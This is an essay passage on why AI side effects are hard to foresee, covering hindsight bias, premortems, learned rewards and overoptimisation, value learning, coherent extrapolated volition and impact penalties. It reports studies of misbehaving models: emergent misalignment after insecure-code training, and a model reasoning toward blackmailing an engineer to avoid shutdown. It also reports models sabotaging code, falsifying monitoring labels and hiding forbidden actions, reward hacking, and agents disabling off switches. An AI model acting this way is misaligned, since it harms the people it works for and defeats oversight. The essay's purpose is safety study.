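After learning that an event happened, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of an 1814 war between British and Gurkha forces. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, on average. Others, whose account also said that the British had won, put the chance at 57 per cent. The same bias makes AI failures, such as a cleaning robot hiding dirt under a rug, seem easier to foresee than they were, so the best evidence of foresight comes from predictions that people recorded beforehand.

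In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, for which they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering a programming request with insecure code and not mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight chosen questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

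When the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not misbehave elsewhere. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered, not only the code itself. Telling a model it was allowed to cheat had a similar effect in Anthropic's later study of programming tasks.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, even though they only had to recognise a possibility on the list, which is much easier than thinking of it. Betley and colleagues had found the effect by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour.

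We cannot tell from this one failure how often experts are wrong, and scientists are more likely to run such a survey when a result has surprised them. In a broader test, reported in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts pairs of ideas from papers on language processing and asked which had performed better. The experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. However, predicting which of two reasonable methods wins by a small margin may be harder than predicting a large side effect. Milli and colleagues' predictions about Twitter's feed, for example, were right more often than not.

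### Aids to foresight

Lengthening an incomplete list, the most obvious remedy, can distort people's sense of the risks as well as improve it. In their original paper, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgements. But splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important, although nothing about the car had changed.

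The kind of hint seems to matter more than the amount of detail. Gettys's group waited until students said they had no more ideas about parking, then gave some of them general strategies, such as finding more room without building anything, and others specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given the general strategies came up with an average of 1.7 new strategies out of a possible six, compared with 0.5 for those given examples. The students already knew enough to think of the extra solutions, but they rarely worked out the general idea from an example.

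This suggests that the general questions someone can draw from a catalogue of AI failures are more useful than the catalogue itself. A designer who reads about a robot that covers dirt with a rug may think only of other ways to cover dirt. If asked how the robot could change what its sensor detects, she may also realise that it could switch off its camera. This method still depends on someone knowing which general question to ask.

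Asking several people also helps, provided they work separately at first. One of the group's tasks was to guess what students were studying from the classes they took. A list made by one person had a 34 per cent chance of including the right answer. Four people who discussed the problem reached 43 per cent, but the combined lists of four people who had worked alone reached 54 per cent, so discussion evidently left people with fewer ideas.

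A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, uses this principle. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed badly, and each writes down reasons for the failure before anyone speaks. A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and that placing it in the past or the future made little difference. Klein has cited the experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it, but the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

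Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself with 178 people who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than the other methods did, including listing the plan's weaknesses. That is useful if people are overconfident, but it does not show that they identified the right weaknesses. The experiment with the Ford dealership suggests that if the organiser describes a particular failure, everyone may explain that one, so it is probably better to say only that the plan failed.

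Language models can suggest more possibilities than a person has time to write down. Farsight, a tool that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, shows developers possible harms while they write instructions for an AI application. In a study with 42 participants, people were better at identifying harms on their own after using it, but the study did not test whether those harms would occur. Wen and colleagues checked predictions against real results. Their specially trained model chose the better research idea 64.4 per cent of the time on the questions where the experts did no better than chance. The general-purpose models they tried in 2025 also did no better than chance, though newer ones may.

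If everyone consults the same model, however, pooling their lists may add very little. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people thought of ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one, participants had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. All the ideas from those who worked without ChatGPT were unique, compared with only 6 per cent from those who used it. Several ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name. People should therefore make their own lists before they ask a model, or ask different models.

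People can also use AI models to test for side effects instead of predicting them. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one AI model to put another through many simulated situations and a third to score the results. It tested 14 models, starting from 111 short instructions. Some models tried to report an organisation's wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. This kind of testing can uncover unexpected behaviour, but it mainly explores situations suggested by the starting instructions. It also shows only how present models behave, which may change as models become more capable.

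### Predicting a stronger optimiser

Most of these experiments probably underestimate how much a person would miss when predicting a strong optimiser. The Oklahoma researchers measured each student against ideas that other students had produced. An idea that occurred to nobody was not on the tree, so it could not count as a miss, but an unforeseen maximum may be that kind of idea. The faults that the car mechanics failed to allow for were also ordinary ones, which they must have repaired many times.

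In other ways the laboratory task was harder than real design work. A design team can work for months, consult people with different backgrounds and test a system before releasing it. The graduate students found only a small share of the individual ideas but almost all of the broad categories, which is encouraging because a designer who can rule out a whole category does not need to list what is in it. But the researchers drew up those categories from the students' own ideas, so nobody knows how many categories were missing.

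The experiments may also not have tested the right skill. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as an action that a person is considering taking, and distinguishes thinking of options from thinking of explanations, which need not involve any action. Predicting an optimiser is different from both, because it requires imagining what something else will do. People leave out important explanations as well as actions. In *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), only 19.9 per cent of participants thought of all three of the explanations that the researchers considered most plausible.

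The Oklahoma experiment closest to the designer's problem was about a hostage crisis. Students imagined that guerrillas had seized the French embassy in a South American country, and had to predict what the French government would do. Some played guerrillas, some hostages and some advisers to the French president, but their predictions were much the same. In a second experiment, the researchers told some of the students playing guerrillas what the French government's objectives were. This made only subtle differences to the actions they listed. Gettys warns that the exercise may have been too artificial to reveal an effect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that knowing an optimiser's objective will enable people to foresee its plans, and these students were only predicting other people.

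## Does the problem go away if a system learns what people want?

A designer might not need to foresee an optimiser's plans if the optimiser recognises and avoids the outcomes she would reject. Unlike the Golem Genie, which takes instructions literally, language models have learned about human values from a great deal of human writing, and they usually respond to what a request means. Some researchers think this removes much of the problem, and one critic argued in 2014 that a very intelligent machine would not have the problem in the first place.

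### A machine that would know what we meant

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argued that stories about literal-minded superintelligent machines contradict themselves. The title refers to a scenario Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker*, in which an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The computer must be intelligent enough that nobody can stop it, yet believe that kindness to people might involve forcing on them something they violently oppose. Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for suggesting something that would make us question a person's sanity.

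Loosemore also considered what would happen when the programmers objected. The machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong and that its design might contain mistakes. The programmers' protest would be good evidence of such a mistake, and the scenario works only if the machine disregards that evidence. Loosemore thought that a machine intelligent enough to notice this contradiction would redesign itself to weigh many weak constraints at once, as human brains do, so that no single goal could override everything else.

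The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala makes the point more simply in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. Suppose developers train a machine on harder and harder requests, from stacking coloured blocks to writing a sonnet and discussing its first line. The machine needs a lot of knowledge about what the speaker means to get these right. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean putting them on dopamine drips would have failed much earlier in training, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

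Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably on the way to solving the problem of specifying human values. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and the answer is usually reasonable. This goes beyond understanding human values, because a machine could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, which would give developers the explicit statement of values that had seemed hard to write. Such a model would judge an explosion to be a bad way to get your mother out of a burning building, even if your wish did not mention explosions.

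A year later, Barnett restated his main point. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected that developers would give a machine a subtly wrong goal and that the machine would pursue it rigidly to an extreme. Language models usually do what the user intended, so he concluded that this particular worry was misguided as a description of current systems.

### Understanding a value without pursuing it

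The standard reply to Loosemore is that a machine can know what people value and still pursue something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, used an analogy to make this point in a research agenda that Barnett quotes. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then find contraceptives abhorrent. The machine with the dopamine drips might likewise agree that its programmers never meant this and carry on, because its goal is to maximise pleasure, not to do what they meant. It could do so without thinking itself infallible. Knowing that it makes mistakes would give it a reason to check whether the drips really maximise pleasure, but not to ask whether pleasure is the right goal.

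Developers could try to give a machine the goal "do what we mean". The traditional objection was that they would have to instil this goal while the machine was too simple to understand it, and by the time it did understand, it might be too powerful to correct. Language models weaken this objection because they learn what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to behave in a particular way. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before surpassing people, which would have been too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language abilities so early.

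Barnett never claimed that GPT-4 cares about human values, so the reply does not refute his narrower claim. But some models act against values they plainly understand. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of a model in a fictional test. The model has learned that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. It notes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail but decides that pursuing its assigned goal matters more, so explaining blackmail to it would not fix the problem.

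Sotala once argued that human values are so complex, and small errors in them so dangerous, that even a careful attempt to build them into a machine would probably fail. He gave up this strong claim after seeing that programs trained on simple language tasks learned a good deal about the world as a by-product, which suggested that complexity alone is not a great obstacle. He still defended the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

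Sotala gave several reasons why a machine might behave well in training and generalise differently later. An acquaintance of his with strong psychopathic traits believed until a rather late age that people cried deliberately, to get sympathy. This person was charming and socially successful despite misunderstanding what other people felt, so good behaviour is weak evidence that someone shares the values behind it. Values may also depend on needs that a machine lacks. People who enjoy meat have a reason to resist the idea that cows matter as much as humans, whereas a machine that never eats might adopt it quickly. And if some people behave decently only because others hold them to account, a machine that learned from them might stop behaving well once nobody could punish it. Sotala did not think these arguments showed that safe AI was impossible, and he had come to believe that capable people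 who took the problem seriously would probably solve it.

### Would slightly different values be a disaster?

If a machine learns human values imperfectly, the outcome depends on how much harm a small error does. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument that value is fragile to people. Some of his friends sincerely think that the futures Yudkowsky warned about, such as endlessly repeated bliss or life in experience machines, would be fine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards, letting them optimise the future without limit would be disastrous.

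The same reasoning applies to two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure. It even applies to one person at different times, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values a little. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust the future to anyone except her present self. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and points out that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would produce a future far better than a worthless one, so at least one of the premises needs qualifying.

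One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that values saturate, meaning that beyond some point more of a good thing adds little, which would leave room for other people's values. But if saturation reduces conflict between people, it might also reduce conflict between people and machines. So the comparison with people makes it harder to believe that any small error in a machine's values would be fatal. It does not show that the errors of real machines are small, and machines probably differ from us more than we differ from each other.

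*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for a less demanding goal than a machine we could trust to optimise everything. It proposes AI systems that follow instructions safely, whose most important motivations are those that lead them to reject options for "rogue behavior". An assistant that had poor taste in music but dependably refused to deceive its users would then be acceptable, because the users could still correct its taste. However, developers would have to train that refusal into it, and their training methods are also imperfect.

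### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers usually teach a language model what people want by collecting comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, describes the standard formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

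If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. The prediction rises to 73 per cent if A is one point ahead, and to 88 per cent if it is two points ahead. Developers adjust the reward model until the predictions based on its scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

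Learning what people want avoids much of the difficulty of writing values down. Someone who could not define a sincere apology can usually say which of two apologies is more sincere. But the learned score is still a proxy, because it predicts people's choices, which imperfectly reflect what they care about. A person may prefer a confident answer because she does not know it is wrong. People also tend to choose flattery, which probably contributed to GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025.

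The formula also discards information. If 73 per cent of people choose A, it puts A one point ahead, whether everyone slightly prefers A or most people like it and the rest find it unbearable. Van Roy adds that the people choosing may keep track of things the machine does not. Someone might prefer the slower of two cleaning routes because she remembers that a baby is asleep next door, while the machine's description of the scene contains only furniture and dirt. The machine might then learn that slow routes are good in themselves. Van Roy concludes that learned rewards often do better than hand-written ones but remain "prone to reward hacking".

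### What happens under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a learned reward fails. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, selected answers that the small models scored highly, and checked how the large model rated them.

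One way to apply pressure is to generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the stand-in's rating followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the ones the language model normally gives. The number a describes how useful the learned reward is at first, and b how quickly its errors take over. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the curve gives:

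| Answers generated | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The best number of answers in this example is about 150. Beyond that, the score being optimised continues to rise while the quality falls. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a slightly different formula but the same general shape. Larger reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The experiment probably understates the difficulty, because it measured only how well the small models imitated the large one, which was itself an imitation of human judgement.

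That work dates from 2022, and its models were tiny by today's standards. Developers have since combined learned scores with other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, though agents exploit tests as well. Recent evidence suggests that learned rewards still fail in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues wanted examples of an AI behaving well in ethical dilemmas, and tried selecting them with the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbots. This worked worse than asking a language model to select the examples of proper behaviour, and they think the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such settings. In May 2026, they listed keeping rewards consistent with Anthropic's stated principles as one of the remaining problems.

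### Mistaking a means for an end

A system that learns rewards from people's choices can also mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell from this choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

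Marklund and colleagues show how confusing a means with an end can lead to the worst possible result, even though the machine would be rewarded for doing what people do. In their example, an agent moves round a loop of three places: a waiting area, a stepping stone and a goal. It must cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and the goal sends it back to the waiting area. At each step it can try to move on or stay where it is, but an attempt to leave the waiting area usually fails.

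Suppose that leaving takes 100 steps on average. The waiting area is worth 0 points per step, the stepping stone costs 1 point and the goal is worth 100. An agent that always tries to move on completes the loop in about 102 steps:

(0 − 1 + 100) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.97 points per step

Nothing does better. Now suppose that the reward treats the stepping stone as slightly good in itself and gives 5 points for it instead of charging 1. The agent can compare two policies:

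always move on: (0 + 5 + 100) ÷ 102 ≈ 1.03 points per step

stay on the stepping stone: 5 points per step

The system therefore stays at the stepping stone forever. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point at every step, the lowest average possible in this world. Even a reward of 1 point for the stepping stone, a hundredth of the goal's value, would be enough to keep it there.

This result depends on the long wait. If leaving the waiting area took only ten steps on average, always moving on would earn 105 points every 12 steps, or 8.75 per step, and the agent would behave as intended. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest where a system can reach the real goal only rarely but can return to a step on the way any number of times.

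They also prove that the standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this mistake. Suppose people compare single steps and choose according to where each step is likely to lead. With unlimited data, the method then learns the long-run prospects of each place instead of its immediate worth. In the example with the 100-step wait, it would score the stepping stone about 97 points higher than the waiting area and the goal about 99 points higher than the waiting area, so the stepping stone would seem almost as good as the goal. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from how the method interprets the choices.

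Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because people had approved of getting closer to the key. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer, until the patient recovers. An AI therapist that had learned to value each short success might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward.

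The company would probably notice and fix this fault, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step. There are more general remedies. When designers write a reward by hand, they can reward progress and subtract the same amount when the agent retreats, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. For learned rewards, Van Roy describes a formula that assumes people also consider the prospects at the end of each sequence they compare, and learns those prospects separately. This should help, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly. Their theorems about disaster cover only the three-place example, and it is still unknown how often the mistake does serious damage elsewhere.

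### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to teach a model principles, and the reasons for them, so that it behaves well in situations nobody thought to include in its training. Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic. In 2025 the company had found that AI models from across the industry sometimes acted very harmfully in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave versions of Claude further training and measured how often these models misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

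The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI does the right thing, but this made surprisingly little difference. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these examples behaved no better, but it was more likely to explain its reasons. In a third set, the AI faced no dilemmas itself but gave thoughtful advice to users about ethical problems in their own lives.

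| Training examples | Size (tokens, or word fragments) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI refuses to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| AI refuses and reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the material. It also improved the model's behaviour more than the dilemmas did in a broader set of automated tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

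In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier models had learned how to behave in conversations but not as agents, and that in an unfamiliar dilemma they behaved like AIs in fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

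*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the reasons matter. The researchers trained each of two models on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models adopted different values. This supports Sotala's worry that the same good behaviour is compatible with several sets of values, and suggests a way for developers to influence which set a model learns.

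These methods still depend on tests that somebody thought to write. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, and they also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models more than four times as large. But the agents could make progress because each fault already had a public test, and an unforeseen side effect has no test until someone notices it.

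Evidence from later in 2026 is less encouraging. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they knew were forbidden. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

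Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, and their accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised much better than another from advice in a conversation to actions in a fictional office. They did not show that it would generalise to everything Claude does, and they say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read what the models do write may miss more of that reasoning.

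### Asking what people would want if they knew more

Even a machine that perfectly learned and pursued what people want today would inherit their mistakes. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should instead do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that knows this should give him box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew too. "Coherent" means the machine should act where the improved wishes of different people agree, and hold back where they conflict.

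This proposal leaves it to the machine to foresee consequences. Nobody would have to predict the dopamine drips, because the machine would infer that informed people would reject them. The proposal is also the most ambitious answer to the problem of unwelcome implications. Owners who rank health above pleasure would not have to discover that this ranking means losing their dog, because the machine would use the ranking they would have chosen after thinking about the dog.

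Philosophers had already developed similar ideas in ideal preference theories, which hold that something is good for you if you would want it with full information. Peter Railton's version avoids the problem that a fully informed person might have different needs. He gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would not be thirsty for anything in particular, but he would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

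Lonnie lacks one fact, and it is easy to imagine him learning it. But the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could hold all the information about whole lives that the theory requires. To compare two lives fairly, you would need to know what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up in a traditional Amish community may be not knowing other ways of living, and someone who remembers many other lives cannot have that experience.

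The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would give a single answer, because a person's outlook changes with each life, and there may be no neutral outlook from which to compare the lives. So much experience might also drive the adviser mad. Or the adviser might come to see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

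These objections are strongest against the claim that full information defines what is good for a person. A machine could work out what several versions of you would choose after a year of reading and conversation, rather than what one who knew everything would choose. But somebody would have to decide what those versions read, whom they talked to and for how long, and different decisions might produce different wishes. Carlsmith makes a related point about reflection in general. People can correct false beliefs about the world by checking them against reality, but if there are no objective moral facts, they cannot check the values they reach by reflection in the same way. Any procedure for improving people's wishes is therefore another objective that can leave something out.

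Some researchers already think today's models would compare well with people by this standard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considered whether he would prefer the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human. He thought it would be close and that he would probably pick Claude, though he remains very worried about future systems. This is an informed judgement about how Claude behaves now, but nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation for either Claude or a person.

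### Who could check the answer?

A better-informed adviser is most useful when it disagrees with people, but they then have to decide whether it has seen something they missed or made a mistake, and they may lack the knowledge to tell. If a machine reported that humanity would, on reflection, want to live without music, most people would suspect a fault. Some people in 1785 would have suspected the same of a machine that reached Bentham's conclusion that sex between men should not be a crime.

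Small extrapolations from what people want now are easier to check than large ones. A machine could predict what a patient would choose after reading about a treatment, and the patient could then read about it and choose. If the machine was right in thousands of such cases, we would have good reason to trust it with similar ones. Its record would be weaker evidence that it could predict what the patient would want after a century of reflection, because nobody could compare that prediction with a real choice. The machine could also be right in the small cases because it had influenced the patients' choices, so someone would have to control what it told them.

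The machine could explain its reasoning, which would help if people could verify the explanation in a few steps, as with Fred's diamond. Yudkowsky used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to that person as they are now. The proposal's potential benefits are greatest where the distance is large, but that is also where people are least able to check the machine's reasoning.

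Yudkowsky also considered a final safeguard: one person, the Last Judge, would review the outcome the machine had planned and could only approve or veto it. The judge would presumably notice if everyone was on a dopamine drip, but would also have to assess an entire future, including harms that might take decades to appear. Even the students who governed Tanaland, a single simulated region, could not foresee a famine there.

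## Can side effects be limited without being listed?

People who cannot assess an entire future can still recognise a bad outcome when someone points it out, so the obvious way to limit side effects is to forbid each one as people discover it. Programmers do this all the time, and Osei's penalty for laying a rug stopped the rug trick in a small simulated room. It works less well when an optimiser has many options, because the best one left after a ban is often a slight variation on the one just forbidden. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

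### Forbidding one thing at a time

Similar options tend to get similar scores. In Osei's room, covering the dirt with a rug scored 24.0 and carrying it to the bin scored 23.9. Suppose the robot could also use a towel, for 23.98 points, or a newspaper, for 23.95. If its designers banned rugs, it would use the towel, and if they then banned towels, it would use the newspaper. It would carry dirt to the bin only after they had banned every covering that scored more than 23.9, and none of these bans would correct the sensor.

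Governments face the same problem when they write laws. When Britain banned particular synthetic drugs, manufacturers altered the molecules slightly and sold the results as "legal highs". In 2016 Parliament instead banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind, and had to exempt products such as alcohol and coffee. A general ban covers variations that nobody has invented yet, but it also blocks harmless things until someone exempts them.

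Banning failures one at a time leaves an optimiser almost as useful as before, since it removes only options that people have rejected. But this works only if people notice each failure and can recover from it. The bans also remove the failures that were easiest to notice, so a strong optimiser may end up causing a failure that nobody can detect.

### Charging for change

An impact penalty is more general, because it also covers changes that nobody has thought of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as:

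total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and β sets the penalty for each unit of change. They prefer penalising irreversible changes to banning them because some tasks require such changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the penalty is half a point for each broken egg or vase. A robot that would gain 0.02 points by walking into the vase will go round it, but a robot that earns ten points for an omelette will still break the eggs.

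The simplest measure of deviation is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase it cannot, so the penalty is already at its maximum and the robot has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability solves this by looking at every state the world could be in, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach:

penalty = average of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

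In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the robot can ever get to a state and 0 if it cannot. Imagine a corridor of three squares with two vases. The robot can stand on any square and each vase can be whole or broken, which makes 12 states, and all of them are reachable at first. Breaking one vase puts six of them out of reach, and breaking both puts nine out of reach:

one vase: 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, two vases: 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

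Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, but only half as much as breaking the first. In a room full of vases, the tenth breakage would add only about a thousandth. The measure also doesn't account for what things are worth. Losing a pen for good would halve the number of reachable states, as breaking a vase does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from people, who would then have to convey some of their values after all.

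The researchers tested the penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box stands between the robot and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. On a scale from 0 for the corner to 1 for the longer route, a robot without a penalty scored 0. A robot with the simplest penalty also scored 0, because neither route lets it restore the starting position exactly. With relative reachability it scored close to 1. However, they set β for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that gave the best true performance. A designer who did not know about the side effect could not choose β this way.

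### Compared with what?

The natural baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so the robot took the dish off the belt to prevent this on the way to its own goal. A badly designed penalty can therefore be worse than none: the robot scored 0 with the relative reachability penalty and this baseline, compared with 0.8 for a robot with no penalty.

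If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the robot never acted, the robot leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline also gives the robot a reason to undo its own good work. In another grid, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot incurred a penalty for as long as the vase stayed whole. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A medical AI with the same baseline might cure a patient, collect its reward and then let the patient die.

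Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. The calculation also projects the later effects of both acting and doing nothing to catch delayed harm, so the robot is penalised for putting a vase on a belt that will later drop it. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline passed the tests with the box, the sushi and the vase.

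The method still works only if doing nothing is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would mean a crash, so the method adds no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. It also gives a robot that has spilt paint no reason to wipe it up, because the spill has become part of the next baseline.

### Keeping other goals within reach

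Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never pursues. It estimates how well it could do at each of them after a proposed action, and how well after doing nothing:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores ÷ total attainable after doing nothing)

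Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, on which the robot could score 10, 8 and 6 after doing nothing. If it jams a crate into a corner, it could score only 10, 3 and 1. If it takes a longer route, it could score 9, 8 and 6. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the penalties are:

crate in the corner: 0.67 × (0 + 5 + 5) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.28

longer route: 0.67 × (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.03

The auxiliary goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the experiments. Turner and colleagues explain that random goals work because a jammed crate or a broken machine gets in the way of many goals at once. Those goals probably include the one the designers should have set, even though nobody has told the robot what it is.

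The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot about to be shut down could do far better at every auxiliary goal if it disabled its off switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Even with the full penalty, a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. The penalty becomes much larger if the method looks several steps ahead when it compares disabling the switch with leaving it alone.

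Penalising every change also makes an agent less useful. In these grids, reaching the goal ended the run and made all the auxiliary goals unreachable, so the robot gained 1 point for finishing but lost λ. When λ was above 1, it never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful, which doesn't require knowing the side effects. But a task such as curing a disease requires large changes to the world, and a λ low enough to permit them might permit harmful ones too.

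*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss of performance on the task.

### Waiting for the real objective

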